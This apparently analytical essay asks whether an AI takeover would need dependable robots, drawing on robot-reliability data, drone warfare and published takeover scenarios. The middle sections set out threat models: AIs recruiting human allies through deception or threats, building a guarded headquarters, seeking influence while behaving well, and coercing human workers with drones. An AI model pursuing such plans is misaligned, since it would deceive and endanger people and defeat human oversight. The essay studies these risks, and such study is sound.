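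Some recent evidence suggests that robots can learn faster. The robotics company Generalist announced in August 2026 that its latest model could complete a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon claimed that its model could do the same from a single video, for tasks of up to ten minutes. Understanding AI reports both as company claims. If the claims are true, they support Cotra's first reply more than her second, because someone who knew the job still had to demonstrate it.

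### Brooks's four time scales

Rodney Brooks has built robots for decades, first at MIT and then at several companies he founded, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), he argues that people make bad forecasts because they mix up four processes that run at very different speeds.

| Process | Time it takes, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
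|---|---|---|
| Research, from idea to solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Artificial neurons date from 1943, but neural networks overtook other image-labelling methods only in 2012 |
| Hype | Very short | Advertisements for AI agents went from absent to almost universal on San Francisco buses in about a year |
| Deployment at scale, from well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Bell Labs began Unix in 1969, and Microsoft adopted Linux, a free version of it, in 2012 |
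| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale | Household electricity, air transport, container shipping |

Brooks writes that once a technology works well in the laboratory, major improvements often arrive every six months or so, and people who see this expect adoption to be just as fast. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he gives an example from his own work on robot navigation. In 1985, he and two researchers in Toulouse independently presented the idea that a robot can correct its map when it recognises a place it has visited before. The method took about thirty years to start to become practical.

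The examples don't measure the third process very well. Brooks measures it from a well-engineered product, but Unix in 1969 and the driverless car near Munich that he heard about in 1987 were both laboratory projects. The examples better support the looser claim that a technology usually needs decades to get from its first demonstration to wide use.

Brooks also chose the examples, and elsewhere on his blog he describes two faster cases. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of 38 per cent a year that he had not foreseen. At that rate, the number of robots would take about 14 years to grow from one million to 100 million, twice as long as if it doubled every year. The other case is the V-2, which Germany fired more than 3,000 times in the last eight months of the Second World War. Brooks notes that a bad enough external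 event can speed up deployment, and *AI 2027* relies on an arms race to do that. But each V-2 had to work only once, so it is a poor guide to how quickly anyone could deploy robots that have to run a power station for years.

In a 2025 talk, *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, Brooks called this a golden age for deploying robots, because phones, electric scooters and smart appliances have made cameras, motors and processors cheap. His scepticism is mostly about humanoids. He expects robot hands in everyday use to remain "pathetic" next to human ones beyond 2036. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

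### How Brooks's predictions have fared

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions*, covering self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He explained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* that he was reacting to what he saw as hype, including fears that all manual labour was about to disappear. Most of the predictions give an earliest year for an event. A few give a latest year, and others put an event beyond his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050.

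Brooks grades his own predictions every January. Brooks (2020) marked five predictions as right, one date as too pessimistic and none as too optimistic. By January 2026, he thought they had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall.

In July 2026, he graded seven more in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, some of them 18 months early. Six were predictions of the "no earlier than" kind, which he counted as right because he saw no chance of the events happening in time:

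- driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities (2028)
- a major city reserving a large area for driverless cars (2027)
- electric cars reaching 30 per cent of US car sales (2027)
- regular orbital flights for paying customers (2027)
- robots that give elderly people several kinds of physical help (2028)
- robots that carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door (2028)

The seventh was that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026, and he conceded that he had been too optimistic. Nineteen predictions remain open.

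A forecaster could go decades without being wrong by predicting that every invention will arrive "no earlier than 2100". Brooks's predictions that something will happen by a given year are therefore a better test of whether he can judge the speed of progress, and he has missed some of them by expecting too much. He also compares his record with forecasts about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Brooks counts 18 that should have come true by the end of 2025, and none had. He picked the list himself, but it is still strong evidence that people who build a technology can be far too optimistic about it.

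Brooks's most doubtful grade concerns driverless taxis that pick up and drop off passengers anywhere within an area of a major city. In 2018 he expected them no earlier than 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. But remote staff sometimes help the cars, and the cars don't always stop where passengers want. Brooks puts such cases in a category called "hemming and hawing", which lets him claim he was still right because companies had promised cars that needed no human help. However, when he graded the prediction about 50 cities, he agreed to count services with remote assistance. By that standard, his 2032 date was probably years too late.

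Brooks's stricter standard is the relevant one for self-sufficient AI, because no people would be left to help the robots remotely. His record is therefore better evidence about how soon robots will work without people than about how soon they will become useful.

### Whether past delays apply when AI does the engineering

A reader asked Brooks whether technology cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. He replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake and that people had made it in every example he gave. That history is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on excitement. But people did the engineering in all of his examples, so they can't show how long the same work would take AI systems that were better engineers than people.

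Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, makes a similar appeal to history in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*. He faults the forecasters for ignoring AI's long record of missed dates, then treats their story as a chain of eight unlikely steps. If each has a 5 per cent chance, the chance that all eight happen is about 4 in 100 billion. This calculation is valid only if the steps are independent, and they clearly aren't, because an AI with superhuman research ability would make several of the later steps much more likely. Marcus also doubted that AI agents would soon help much with AI research, but coding agents have since improved faster than even the AI Futures Project expected.

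Brooks attributes slow software adoption to customers who wait to see how others fare, or who don't want to change how they work. An AI that managed the factories itself would not have to persuade such customers. It would still face physical delays, because mines and factories take time to build, and finding out how long a motor lasts means running it until it wears out. According to the article in Understanding AI, the engineering problems of legged robots "don't necessarily benefit from quicker AI progress". This seems too strong, because part of fixing a fault like Agility's is diagnosing it, which better AI should speed up.

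Suppose, for illustration, that a robot takes 20 years to get from prototype to mass use: eight years of design and debugging, six of field testing, and six of building factories and winning customers. If AI makes only the design work ten times faster, the total falls to about 13 years. If AI also halves the other two stages, the total falls to about seven. Finishing in two years, as in the fastest scenarios, would require AI to speed up every stage about tenfold.

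The case that dependable robots will take decades is strong if people continue to run companies and do most of the engineering, but much weaker if AI systems become far better engineers than people, because nobody knows how much of the physical work they could speed up. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably find a way to replace human bodies, but it might need a radically different technology and decades to develop it. He compares the problem to building a mechanical bird that can land on a branch, which engineers still can't do after a century of building aeroplanes. Human hands also heal, which nothing made by conventional manufacturing can do. Cotra replied that AI might skip ordinary robots and develop biologically inspired machines first.

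Lee said he would expect self-sufficient AI sooner if the number of humanoids rose rapidly while they became cheaper and easier to repair, even if their hands were still poor. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra disagrees on the second point because she would also count specialised machines that took over more of the work of producing chips and power.

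## The view that a takeover would not need dependable robots

Cotra and Lee disagree about when machines could keep AI systems running without people. But an AI might be able to take over before then, because it would not need to replace the people who run power stations and chip factories if it controlled them.

### Power, survival and killing

The word "takeover" covers outcomes that require very different capabilities from machines. AI systems might hold enough power that no human group could overrule them, while people still did the physical work. They might be able to survive without people, which Cotra calls self-sufficiency. Or they might kill everyone.

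| Outcome | Who keeps the chips and power stations running | Must machines be able to maintain themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems hold decisive power | Mostly people | No |
| AI systems can survive without people | Machines | Yes |
| AI systems kill everyone and survive | Machines | Yes |

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, but she finds it plausible that they could take firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

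The requirement for self-maintaining machines applies only to an AI that wants to outlast its victims and plans well enough to do so. An AI that miscalculated, or didn't care about its own survival, could kill people and then shut down when the power failed. Biological weapons, which appear in several scenarios, might let it do this without any robots.

An AI could also take control first and build robots later. On the podcast of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that AI systems better than the top human experts at all computer-based work could probably use human labour to build their own robots. She thought they might be able to run the whole chip supply chain within a year or two, and would want to do so whether or not they had already taken over. If Lee is right that good robots will take decades, an AI that took control first would have to keep people working for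 it that long.

### Two older versions of the argument

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in his Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could defeat humanity without starting out with bodies. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. Enslaving or containing people would leave a workforce alive.

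Karnofsky thinks AIs no smarter than people could take over by sheer numbers. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, enough for 300 million copies to work for a year. That is between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The inputs come from an older report by Cotra and are very uncertain. The copies would be software, so they could not do physical work by themselves.

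In Karnofsky's scenario, people do most of the physical work. AIs could make money online and recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy land for an "AI headquarters". Since the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might find it hard to recognise the danger. Once the headquarters had enough weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Karnofsky also expects AIs to take remote control of robots and military equipment. He compares the situation to an attack by a huge population of skilled people on another planet whose only link to Earth is the internet.

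People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs but thinks a large population of them would find a way to protect itself. Electricity seems a bigger problem than he allows. Human allies could rent a data centre, but most of the staff at the nearest power station would not be allies. The AIs' headquarters would therefore need its own generators and fuel, or some threat that stopped people from cutting the power.

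In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a loss of control that needs no central coordination. Companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI systems. Some of these systems have learned to seek influence, and they behave well as long as good behaviour gains them influence. In one version, nothing dramatic happens until military leaders give an order and find that it has no effect. They panic and try to respond, but their response runs into the same problem.

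Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, objected in the comments that readers would wrongly picture a takeover without robot armies, because by then any army worth having would be robotic. Christiano replied that people would be in trouble with or without a literal robot army, because they would probably lose control before machines could defeat a united humanity. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later.

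Shulman was right to press the point, because an AI can block a general's order to fire only if the order reaches the weapons through software. If soldiers hold the weapons, the AI needs soldiers who will obey it. Another reader could easily imagine AI systems winning mostly through persuasion, with people doing most of the fighting against each other. Even a robotic army could rely on human mechanics, so Christiano's story does not require robots that can repair themselves.

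### AI-directed human labour

In a debate with Lee, Cotra describes how an AI might get physical work done without good robots. People would wear earpieces and head-mounted cameras, and the AI would watch their work and tell them what to do next. A worker with no electrical training might replace a part in a substation this way. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society like this a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost.

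Davidson and Hadshar's estimate for Forethought that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold comes from multiplying three gains:

- Workers would become about twice as productive, because constant advice would bring the average worker closer to the best. Studies within single firms find that the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better planning and organisation would roughly triple output, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm.
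- The number of manual workers might double as AI took over office work.

The product is 12, which they round to about ten. This estimate is probably too high. The gains overlap, since some firms are more productive partly because they hire better workers. Those firms also own better machines, which an earpiece can't supply. Twice as many workers would also need more tools and materials. But an AI could hold power without any of this extra output, as long as people kept doing the work they do today.

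Lee's main objection is that people would not put up with working for a hostile AI. That depends on what they know and what they get in return, and people who don't think of themselves as doing so have little reason to refuse. In *AI 2027*, workers take such jobs for high pay while their governments still appear to be in charge. In Christiano's story, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone badly wrong.

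People also follow remote instructions under much worse conditions. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Jack Watling (2025) describes Russian soldiers creeping towards Ukrainian positions in groups of two to five, with radios hanging from their necks. A command post tracks them with a drone and guides them to their hiding places. This suggests that people can be directed step by step from a distance even in very dangerous work. It doesn't show that they would obey an AI, because human officers give these orders and a state enforces them.

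Lee's objection is much stronger if the takeover is open. Workers who knew what had happened could strike, or do their jobs badly and blame the instructions. The AI could punish some of them, but if it killed very many, it would lose labour it needed. The workers would have some power over it for as long as it depended on them.

### How many people the AI would need

The workers' power would depend partly on how many of them the AI needed. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production, find out what people and robots each do in it, and track how many people are needed over time. She also wants to know how many of these people need specialist skills and how many could follow directions.

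If the AI needed tens of millions of workers, it would have to run something like a large country. The workers would be spread across many places and would need food, housing and medical care, so the AI would also depend on the people who provided those. It could hardly recruit so many people in secret or guard them all, so it would probably have to work through governments and companies that most people still obeyed.

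Cotra thinks that once an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of human workers, it could rely on coerced people or willing defectors. A single company could employ them all, or armed guards could hold them in one place. The human allies who help the AIs get started in Karnofsky's essay could then be the entire workforce. The AI would no longer need anyone else, so it could kill nearly all of humanity without being fully self-sufficient. The remaining workers could still bring it down by refusing to work, but a few thousand people would be far easier to watch, threaten or reward than tens of millions.

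Lee finds it implausible that thousands of people would be enough, because the tasks that machines can't quite finish are scattered around the world. His own rough guess is tens of millions, but that is for a whole society, and AI systems alone might need fewer. Cotra's figure of thousands also assumes that these people would work alongside millions of robots, which is a demanding condition.

The number of people needed to help those robots would depend on how often the robots got stuck. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose five million robots each work 20 hours a day, each call for help takes a person half an hour, and people work eight-hour days with no travel time.

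| Average working time between calls for help (illustrative) | People needed |
|---|---|
| 10 hours | 625,000 |
| 100 hours | 62,500 |
| 1,000 hours | 6,250 |
| 6,250 hours | 1,000 |

With only a thousand human helpers, the AI would need robots that ran for about ten months between calls for help. The *Habilis-β* humanoid ran for little more than two minutes. Travel between scattered sites would raise all the numbers in the table. An AI without dependable robots could therefore plausibly rule through a very large human workforce, but not through a tiny one.

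### Weapons that can afford to fail

An AI might also need force to make people obey, and machines can be useful in war even if they fail most of the time. The best evidence comes from Ukraine. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, puts Ukrainian production at nearly two million drones in 2024. In July 2026, President Zelensky said the country was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). A government at war has reasons to exaggerate, but production has clearly grown very fast.

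Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles. The most common types carry explosives and fly into their targets, so each can strike at most once. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, kept statistics during six months with an FPV team in 2024 and 2025. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 per cent of flights hit the intended target and exploded. The rate falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions the team had to turn down because of weather, technical faults or jamming. About a quarter of the drones had a fault that stopped them from taking off, and enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of flights. These figures come from one team, and other units' results may differ.

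According to CSIS, autonomous navigation, which steers a drone without a constant radio link, raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so crews often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent with each other. If drones fail independently and each has a 15 per cent chance of hitting, eight of them have about a 73 per cent chance of at least one hit, roughly the same as one drone with the software. But CSIS relied on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in good results.

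AI guidance was rare at first. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of that year's production. Trench Art, a publication that covers the war, reported in 2026 that AI targeting had become widespread on short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026. It argued that this had largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay described.

Long-range drones fail far more often when they attack defended sites. A RUSI study, summarised in dev.ua's *Russian air defense misses approximately 10% of strike drones*, found that when Ukraine launches 100 to 150 drones at a well-protected target, about 10 get through. Ukraine keeps launching them, whereas nobody would keep using a maintenance robot that completed fewer than one repair in ten.

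Even with these failure rates, the total effect is large. Ukraine's defence minister claimed 819,737 successful strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025, all confirmed on video, and said that drones destroyed more than 80 per cent of enemy targets, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. Jajcay's experience is a reason for caution about such totals, because most of his team's flights were against targets that mortars or other weapons had already hit.

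### The people behind the drones

Ukraine's drones still depend heavily on people. CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield, and people still made the decision to attack. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated all the machines by remote control.

Jajcay's pilots flew with the help of a navigator, who followed the target through reconnaissance drones and gave spoken directions. Drone teams also had to agree on radio frequencies with their neighbours, and sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. Crews tried to fix the software of faulty drones or took them apart for spares. An AI could take over most of the flying and coordination. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in as little as half an hour to a day, whereas Jajcay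 says the standard pilot course takes about five weeks. People or other machines would still have to carry the drones to the front and prepare them for launch.

Drone crews are also vulnerable. Watling writes that Russian forces systematically hunt Ukrainian drone pilots to push them back from the front and shorten their drones' reach. An AI that flew its own drones would have no pilots near the front, but its opponents could attack its radio links, depots and launch crews.

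### Whether expendable weapons can hold power

Drones have been better at stopping movement than at holding ground. Watling describes a belt about 30 kilometres deep in which Ukrainian drones can systematically attack Russian forces. But Ukraine has too few infantry, and small groups of Russian soldiers slip through the gaps. Ukrainian units that retake ground still have to clear it and keep watch over it. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* pointed out in 2025 that Ukraine was slowly losing territory despite being a world leader in drone warfare.

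The situation had changed by 2026. In *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Horowitz credits drones' longer range and greater autonomy, and successes in the Black Sea, with reversing Russia's recent gains. Better drones can therefore do some of the work that used to require soldiers, but no army in this war has held its front with drones alone.

An AI ruling over civilians might have an easier job than an army facing another army. If it could make resistance too dangerous to attempt, it would not have to hold trenches, and if people believed the threat, it would seldom have to fire. A serious revolt would be harder to put down, because single-use weapons run out. If the AI used ten million drones a year, or about 27,000 a day, a stockpile of a million would last a little over five weeks. It would also need a source of parts and money. China has banned the sale of key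 drone components to Ukraine, and Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that the ministry attributes its growing deliveries partly to support from abroad.

Until robots can run the factories, people have to build replacements for the machines that break. During that time, an AI could rule as human dictators do, with weapons made by the people it ruled. This arrangement doesn't require dependable robots, and it could last for a long time if most people found it safer to go to work than to resist. But if enough workers stopped at once, killing them with drones would leave nobody to do their jobs, so the AI would have to get them back to work before its weapons, spare parts or electricity ran out.

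## How reliably robots handle objects in factories, warehouses and homes

To stop relying on human workers, an AI would need machines that could do their jobs day after day. Factories already have one kind of robot this dependable, the industrial arm, which is bolted to the floor and can repeat a programmed movement for years with routine maintenance.

Engineers get this dependability largely by removing variation from the arm's surroundings. In the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, six-jointed arms weld sheet-metal parts for cars. A worker takes the parts out of racks or bins, even if they are lying at odd angles, and places them on a fixture that holds them in position, so the arms don't have to search for them.

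Each machine on a production line has to be available nearly all the time. Suppose a line has 100 machines that stop independently, and the whole line halts whenever one of them stops. The line runs about 90 per cent of the time if each machine is available 99.9 per cent of the time, but only 37 per cent if each is available 99 per cent of the time. Real lines reduce this effect by keeping small stocks of half-finished goods between stations.

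Humanoid makers want their robots to take over the jobs around robot arms, where people still deal with the variation. But in most of the jobs humanoids have done so far, someone had already removed much of that variation.

### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure AI, an American start-up, used its Figure 02 humanoid to load parts at BMW's Spartanburg plant. The robot had to place three metal parts on the welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the deployment lasted 11 months, with ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. BMW Group says it lasted ten months and confirms that the robot supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots were used.

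The period of regular work was probably shorter than 11 months. At ten hours a day, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot, and Figure also mentions six months of daily running. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until some time in March 2025, a Figure robot had only practised outside production hours. After that, a single robot did the same limited job on the live line. In February, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, had claimed that a "fleet" of its robots was already working for BMW.

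Figure set three targets for the job:

- a cycle of 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading
- all three parts loaded correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles in each shift
- no occasion in a shift when a person had to pause or reset the robot

The company published these targets without saying whether the robot met them. A ten-hour shift has room for about 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot with 99 per cent accuracy would still make about four loading mistakes per shift. To finish the shift without an intervention, it would have to notice and correct those mistakes itself.

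The published totals imply that the robot averaged roughly one cycle every 150 seconds, since 90,000 parts at three per cycle make 30,000 cycles over 1,250 hours. That is a little over half the work that the 84-second target would have allowed. This doesn't prove the robot was slow, because the running time may include tests, and the robot would have had to wait whenever the line stopped.

Figure describes hardware failures as minimal but gives no count, so outsiders cannot calculate the mean time between failures (MTBF). The company says the forearm failed most often.

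In 2026, Figure returned to Spartanburg with its next model, Figure 03, for a harder job. The robot picks car parts out of containers, puts each in the correct slot for the assembly line, and pulls a heavy cart. The parts may be shifted, turned or partly hidden, so the robot has to adjust its movements each time. This is a much better test than loading sheet metal, because most of the job is handling variation. So far, though, Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) describes only a first demonstration and gives no performance figures.

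### Two hundred hours of sorting packages

Figure 03 has also sorted packages in a public livestream. Three robots took turns at a conveyor belt, finding the barcode on each package and placing the package barcode down. Figure had planned an eight-hour shift but extended it to 20 hours and then to 200. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that the robots handled 249,560 packages and that, according to Adcock, none of the robots failed. Each robot's battery lasted about four hours, and another robot took over while it charged.

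A livestream is better evidence than an edited clip, because the company can't cut out the failures. The robots were also fast. In an earlier ten-hour contest, one averaged 2.83 seconds per package, compared with 2.79 for a human intern, and the average over the 200 hours was 2.9 seconds.

But Adcock was talking about breakdowns. The robots did drop some packages and misplace others. The roboticist Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, noticed barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the belt, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. She found the length of the run impressive, but thought the machines looked more like a "science project" than something ready for a real logistics centre, where sorting involves much more than turning packages over.

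The reports give no error rate. If the robots mishandled one package in 100, they made about 2,500 mistakes, and if they mishandled one in 1,000, about 250. Counting the mistakes in the stream would give a precise rate, with a margin of error of only about 0.04 percentage points either way if the rate were 1 per cent. That rate would apply only to this belt and this mix of packages, and might be much worse elsewhere.

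The run is much weaker evidence about breakdowns. Since the robots took turns, it amounts to about 200 hours of work by one robot. By the rule of three, 200 hours without a breakdown is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a mean time between failures as low as 67 hours, a third of that time.

The true MTBF may be far longer, but Figure would need a larger test to show it. Showing an MTBF of at least 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 hours of operation without a breakdown. Figure could reach that total in the same eight days by running 15 belts, but the test would still not reveal slow wear.

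### Digit in the warehouse

Agility Robotics has a longer record with paying customers. After a trial in late 2023, the logistics company GXO (2024) announced a multi-year agreement in June 2024 to use Agility's Digit robots, and called it the industry's first formal commercial deployment of humanoids. GXO pays for the robots as a service. In a warehouse near Atlanta that serves the clothing brand Spanx, they lift plastic boxes off smaller mobile robots and put them on a conveyor. Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics* mentions a "small fleet" but doesn't give the number of robots.

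By November 2025, these robots had moved more than 100,000 totes, according to Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025). Spread over the working days since the agreement, that is about 270 a day for the whole fleet, or roughly one every two minutes in an eight-hour shift. A slow start probably lowered the average, and the warehouse may not have had more totes for the robots to move. The total is therefore better evidence of long-term use by a customer than of speed.

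Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports that Agility puts Digit's accuracy over those totes at about 98 per cent. If this is the share of totes moved correctly, the robots got about 2,000 wrong, or five or six each working day. The figure comes without a definition, so a tote slightly out of place might count the same as one dropped on the floor.

Even so, a 98 per cent success rate appears to be good enough for GXO, which plans to use Digit at two more warehouses, in North Carolina and Tennessee, from early 2027. Universal Robots considers a system that fails once in a hundred cycles non-deployable, and Digit seems to fail about twice that often. That standard may be right for a car line, but a misplaced tote usually delays only one order, and someone can pick it up. The expansion is limited evidence that the robots save money, because the companies have not disclosed operating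 costs, labour savings or the number of robots, as Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026) points out.

Other customers have signed up after trials. Agility Robotics announced that Toyota's Canadian manufacturing company chose Digit after evaluating several robots, but again gave no performance figures. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* reports commitments covering nine customer sites and more than 65,000 hours of operation. Agility doesn't disclose how many robots it has deployed, but Begeek's *Agility Robotics défie Tesla avec son hub géant à Fremont* reports that outside observers think several dozen are in trials or paid work.

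Data from those 65,000 hours could resolve many of the questions left open by Figure's livestream. If Digit broke down once every 100 hours on average, for instance, there would have been about 650 breakdowns, enough to estimate that average to within about 8 per cent. Agility presumably knows the real average, since its fleet software tracks availability, throughput and the average time between incidents, but it has advertised the hours without the number of incidents.

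The layout of Digit's workplaces has also made its job easier. Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde* notes that physical barriers have separated the current model, Digit 4, from employees. With the barriers in place, nobody steps in front of the robot or moves a tote while it is reaching. The barriers also protect people from a heavy machine that could fall on them. A two-legged robot is hard to make safe by conventional means because it may topple over if it loses power while standing.

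Agility designed the next model, Digit 5, to work near people without barriers. Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* describes sensors that detect people and a separate safety controller that can make the robot move away, stop or sit down if someone gets too close. GXO's new sites will start with Digit 4 and switch once Digit 5 is commercially available, so the new safety system is still unproven in ordinary warehouse work. Digit 5 could be safer but get less done if the system stops it every time someone walks past.

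Charging has also limited how long robots can work. Digit 4 works for two hours for every hour it charges, so it could work at most 16 hours a day even if it never broke down. Digit 5 should run for 90 minutes on a nine-minute charge, and Agility expects it to work more than 20 hours a day. When Davidson and Hadshar calculated how quickly a robot would pay for itself, they assumed it would work day and night. Digit 4 could not have done that, but Digit 5 might come close if repairs are quick.

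### Xiaomi's nut station

The Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi has published more useful figures than most companies. In March 2026, it reported a trial in its electric-car plant, where humanoid robots picked self-tapping nuts from an automatic feeder and loaded them at an assembly station. According to Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line*, the robots worked by themselves for three hours, kept up with the line's fastest pace of 76 seconds per cycle, and succeeded on both sides of the station at once in 90.2 per cent of cycles. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) adds that the trial used two robots and that Xiaomi called it an "internship".

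At 76 seconds per cycle, about 142 cycles fit in three hours, so the robots failed about 14 times, or once every 13 minutes. With a sample this size, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 84 to 94 per cent. A cycle counted as a success only if both sides succeeded, so the success rate for each side alone would be higher, at about 95 per cent if the two sides failed independently.

Four months later, the station's success rate had risen to 98 per cent, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). Like the earlier figure, the July one covers both sides of the station, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*, so the two rates are roughly comparable. The robots still failed about twice as often as people, in 2 per cent of cycles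 instead of 1.

Reducing failures almost fivefold in four months is impressive progress, but the cause is unclear. Xiaomi didn't name the robot model, so better software, new hardware and changes to the station could all have contributed. Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* notes that the company also gave no cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts handled. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the robots made fewer mistakes by slowing down.

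By July, Xiaomi had also given the robots two new jobs, sorting flexible side panels for centre consoles and folding up parts bins for recycling. The success rate was 90 per cent for both, about the same as for the nuts in March. This suggests the robots still need months of refinement for each new job, even when the same company has just refined them for another. A company with many robots could refine several jobs at once, but it would need engineers or very good AI systems for each.

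Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, expects to use large numbers of humanoids in the company's factories within five years. In TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026), he says that their mean time between failures (MTBF) is steadily improving, but the article gives no figure. Tesla, which also hopes to use humanoids on a large scale, is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, Begeek wrote that Tesla had yet to properly launch its Optimus robot and that production was due to begin in Fremont, California, that year.

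### Learning from practice, in cafés, boxes and laundry

Robot foundation models might shorten this job-by-job refinement. Such a model learns many tasks from a large collection of recorded movements, and engineers then adapt it to a particular job. In much of the early training, the robot learns to copy what human operators did while controlling it. Small errors can then take the robot into situations the operators never showed it, where it makes larger errors. Imitation also can't make the robot better than the people it copies.

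In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops robot foundation models, tried to overcome both weaknesses by letting robots practise. They first trained their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then set it to work on one task at a time and recorded which attempts succeeded. In some attempts, a human expert took over by teleoperation when the robot made a mistake, which gave the model examples of how to recover.

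A second neural network learned from these recordings to estimate how far the robot was from finishing the task at any moment. The researchers used its estimates to work out whether each action had helped. They call the measure the action's advantage, and in simplified form it is:

advantage = reward during the action + value afterwards − value before

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each second of work counts as a reward of −1, and the value of a situation is minus the number of seconds still needed. The network predicts that a robot folding a shirt needs another 40 seconds. The robot spends five seconds pulling on a sleeve and then needs only 30 more. The advantage is −5 − 30 + 40 = +5, because the task will take five seconds less than the network had predicted. If the sleeve had tangled and the robot then needed 50 more seconds, the advantage would have been −15.

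Amin and colleagues trained the robot's model on all of the recordings, good and bad, labeling each action by whether its advantage was high enough to count as an improvement. When the robot goes to work, it is instructed to choose the kind of actions that were labeled as improvements. Mistakes remain useful as training data under this method, whereas methods that copy only the best attempts discard most of them. The team can then repeat the cycle of practice and training.

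On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Afterwards, the system made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging. In a home it had not seen before, it folded unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours without interruption.

The laundry trial is especially relevant to takeover scenarios because nobody had arranged the home like a production line, but it is a small trial. By the rule of three, two hours without an interruption are compatible with one interruption every 40 minutes on average. The 13 hours of espresso, if nobody had to help the robot, are compatible with one every four hours or slightly more. Long runs also don't show that every drink or folded shirt was acceptable. The home was new to the robot, but folding was not, so the trial shows that a learned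 skill can carry over to a new place, but not that the robot could do any chore there.

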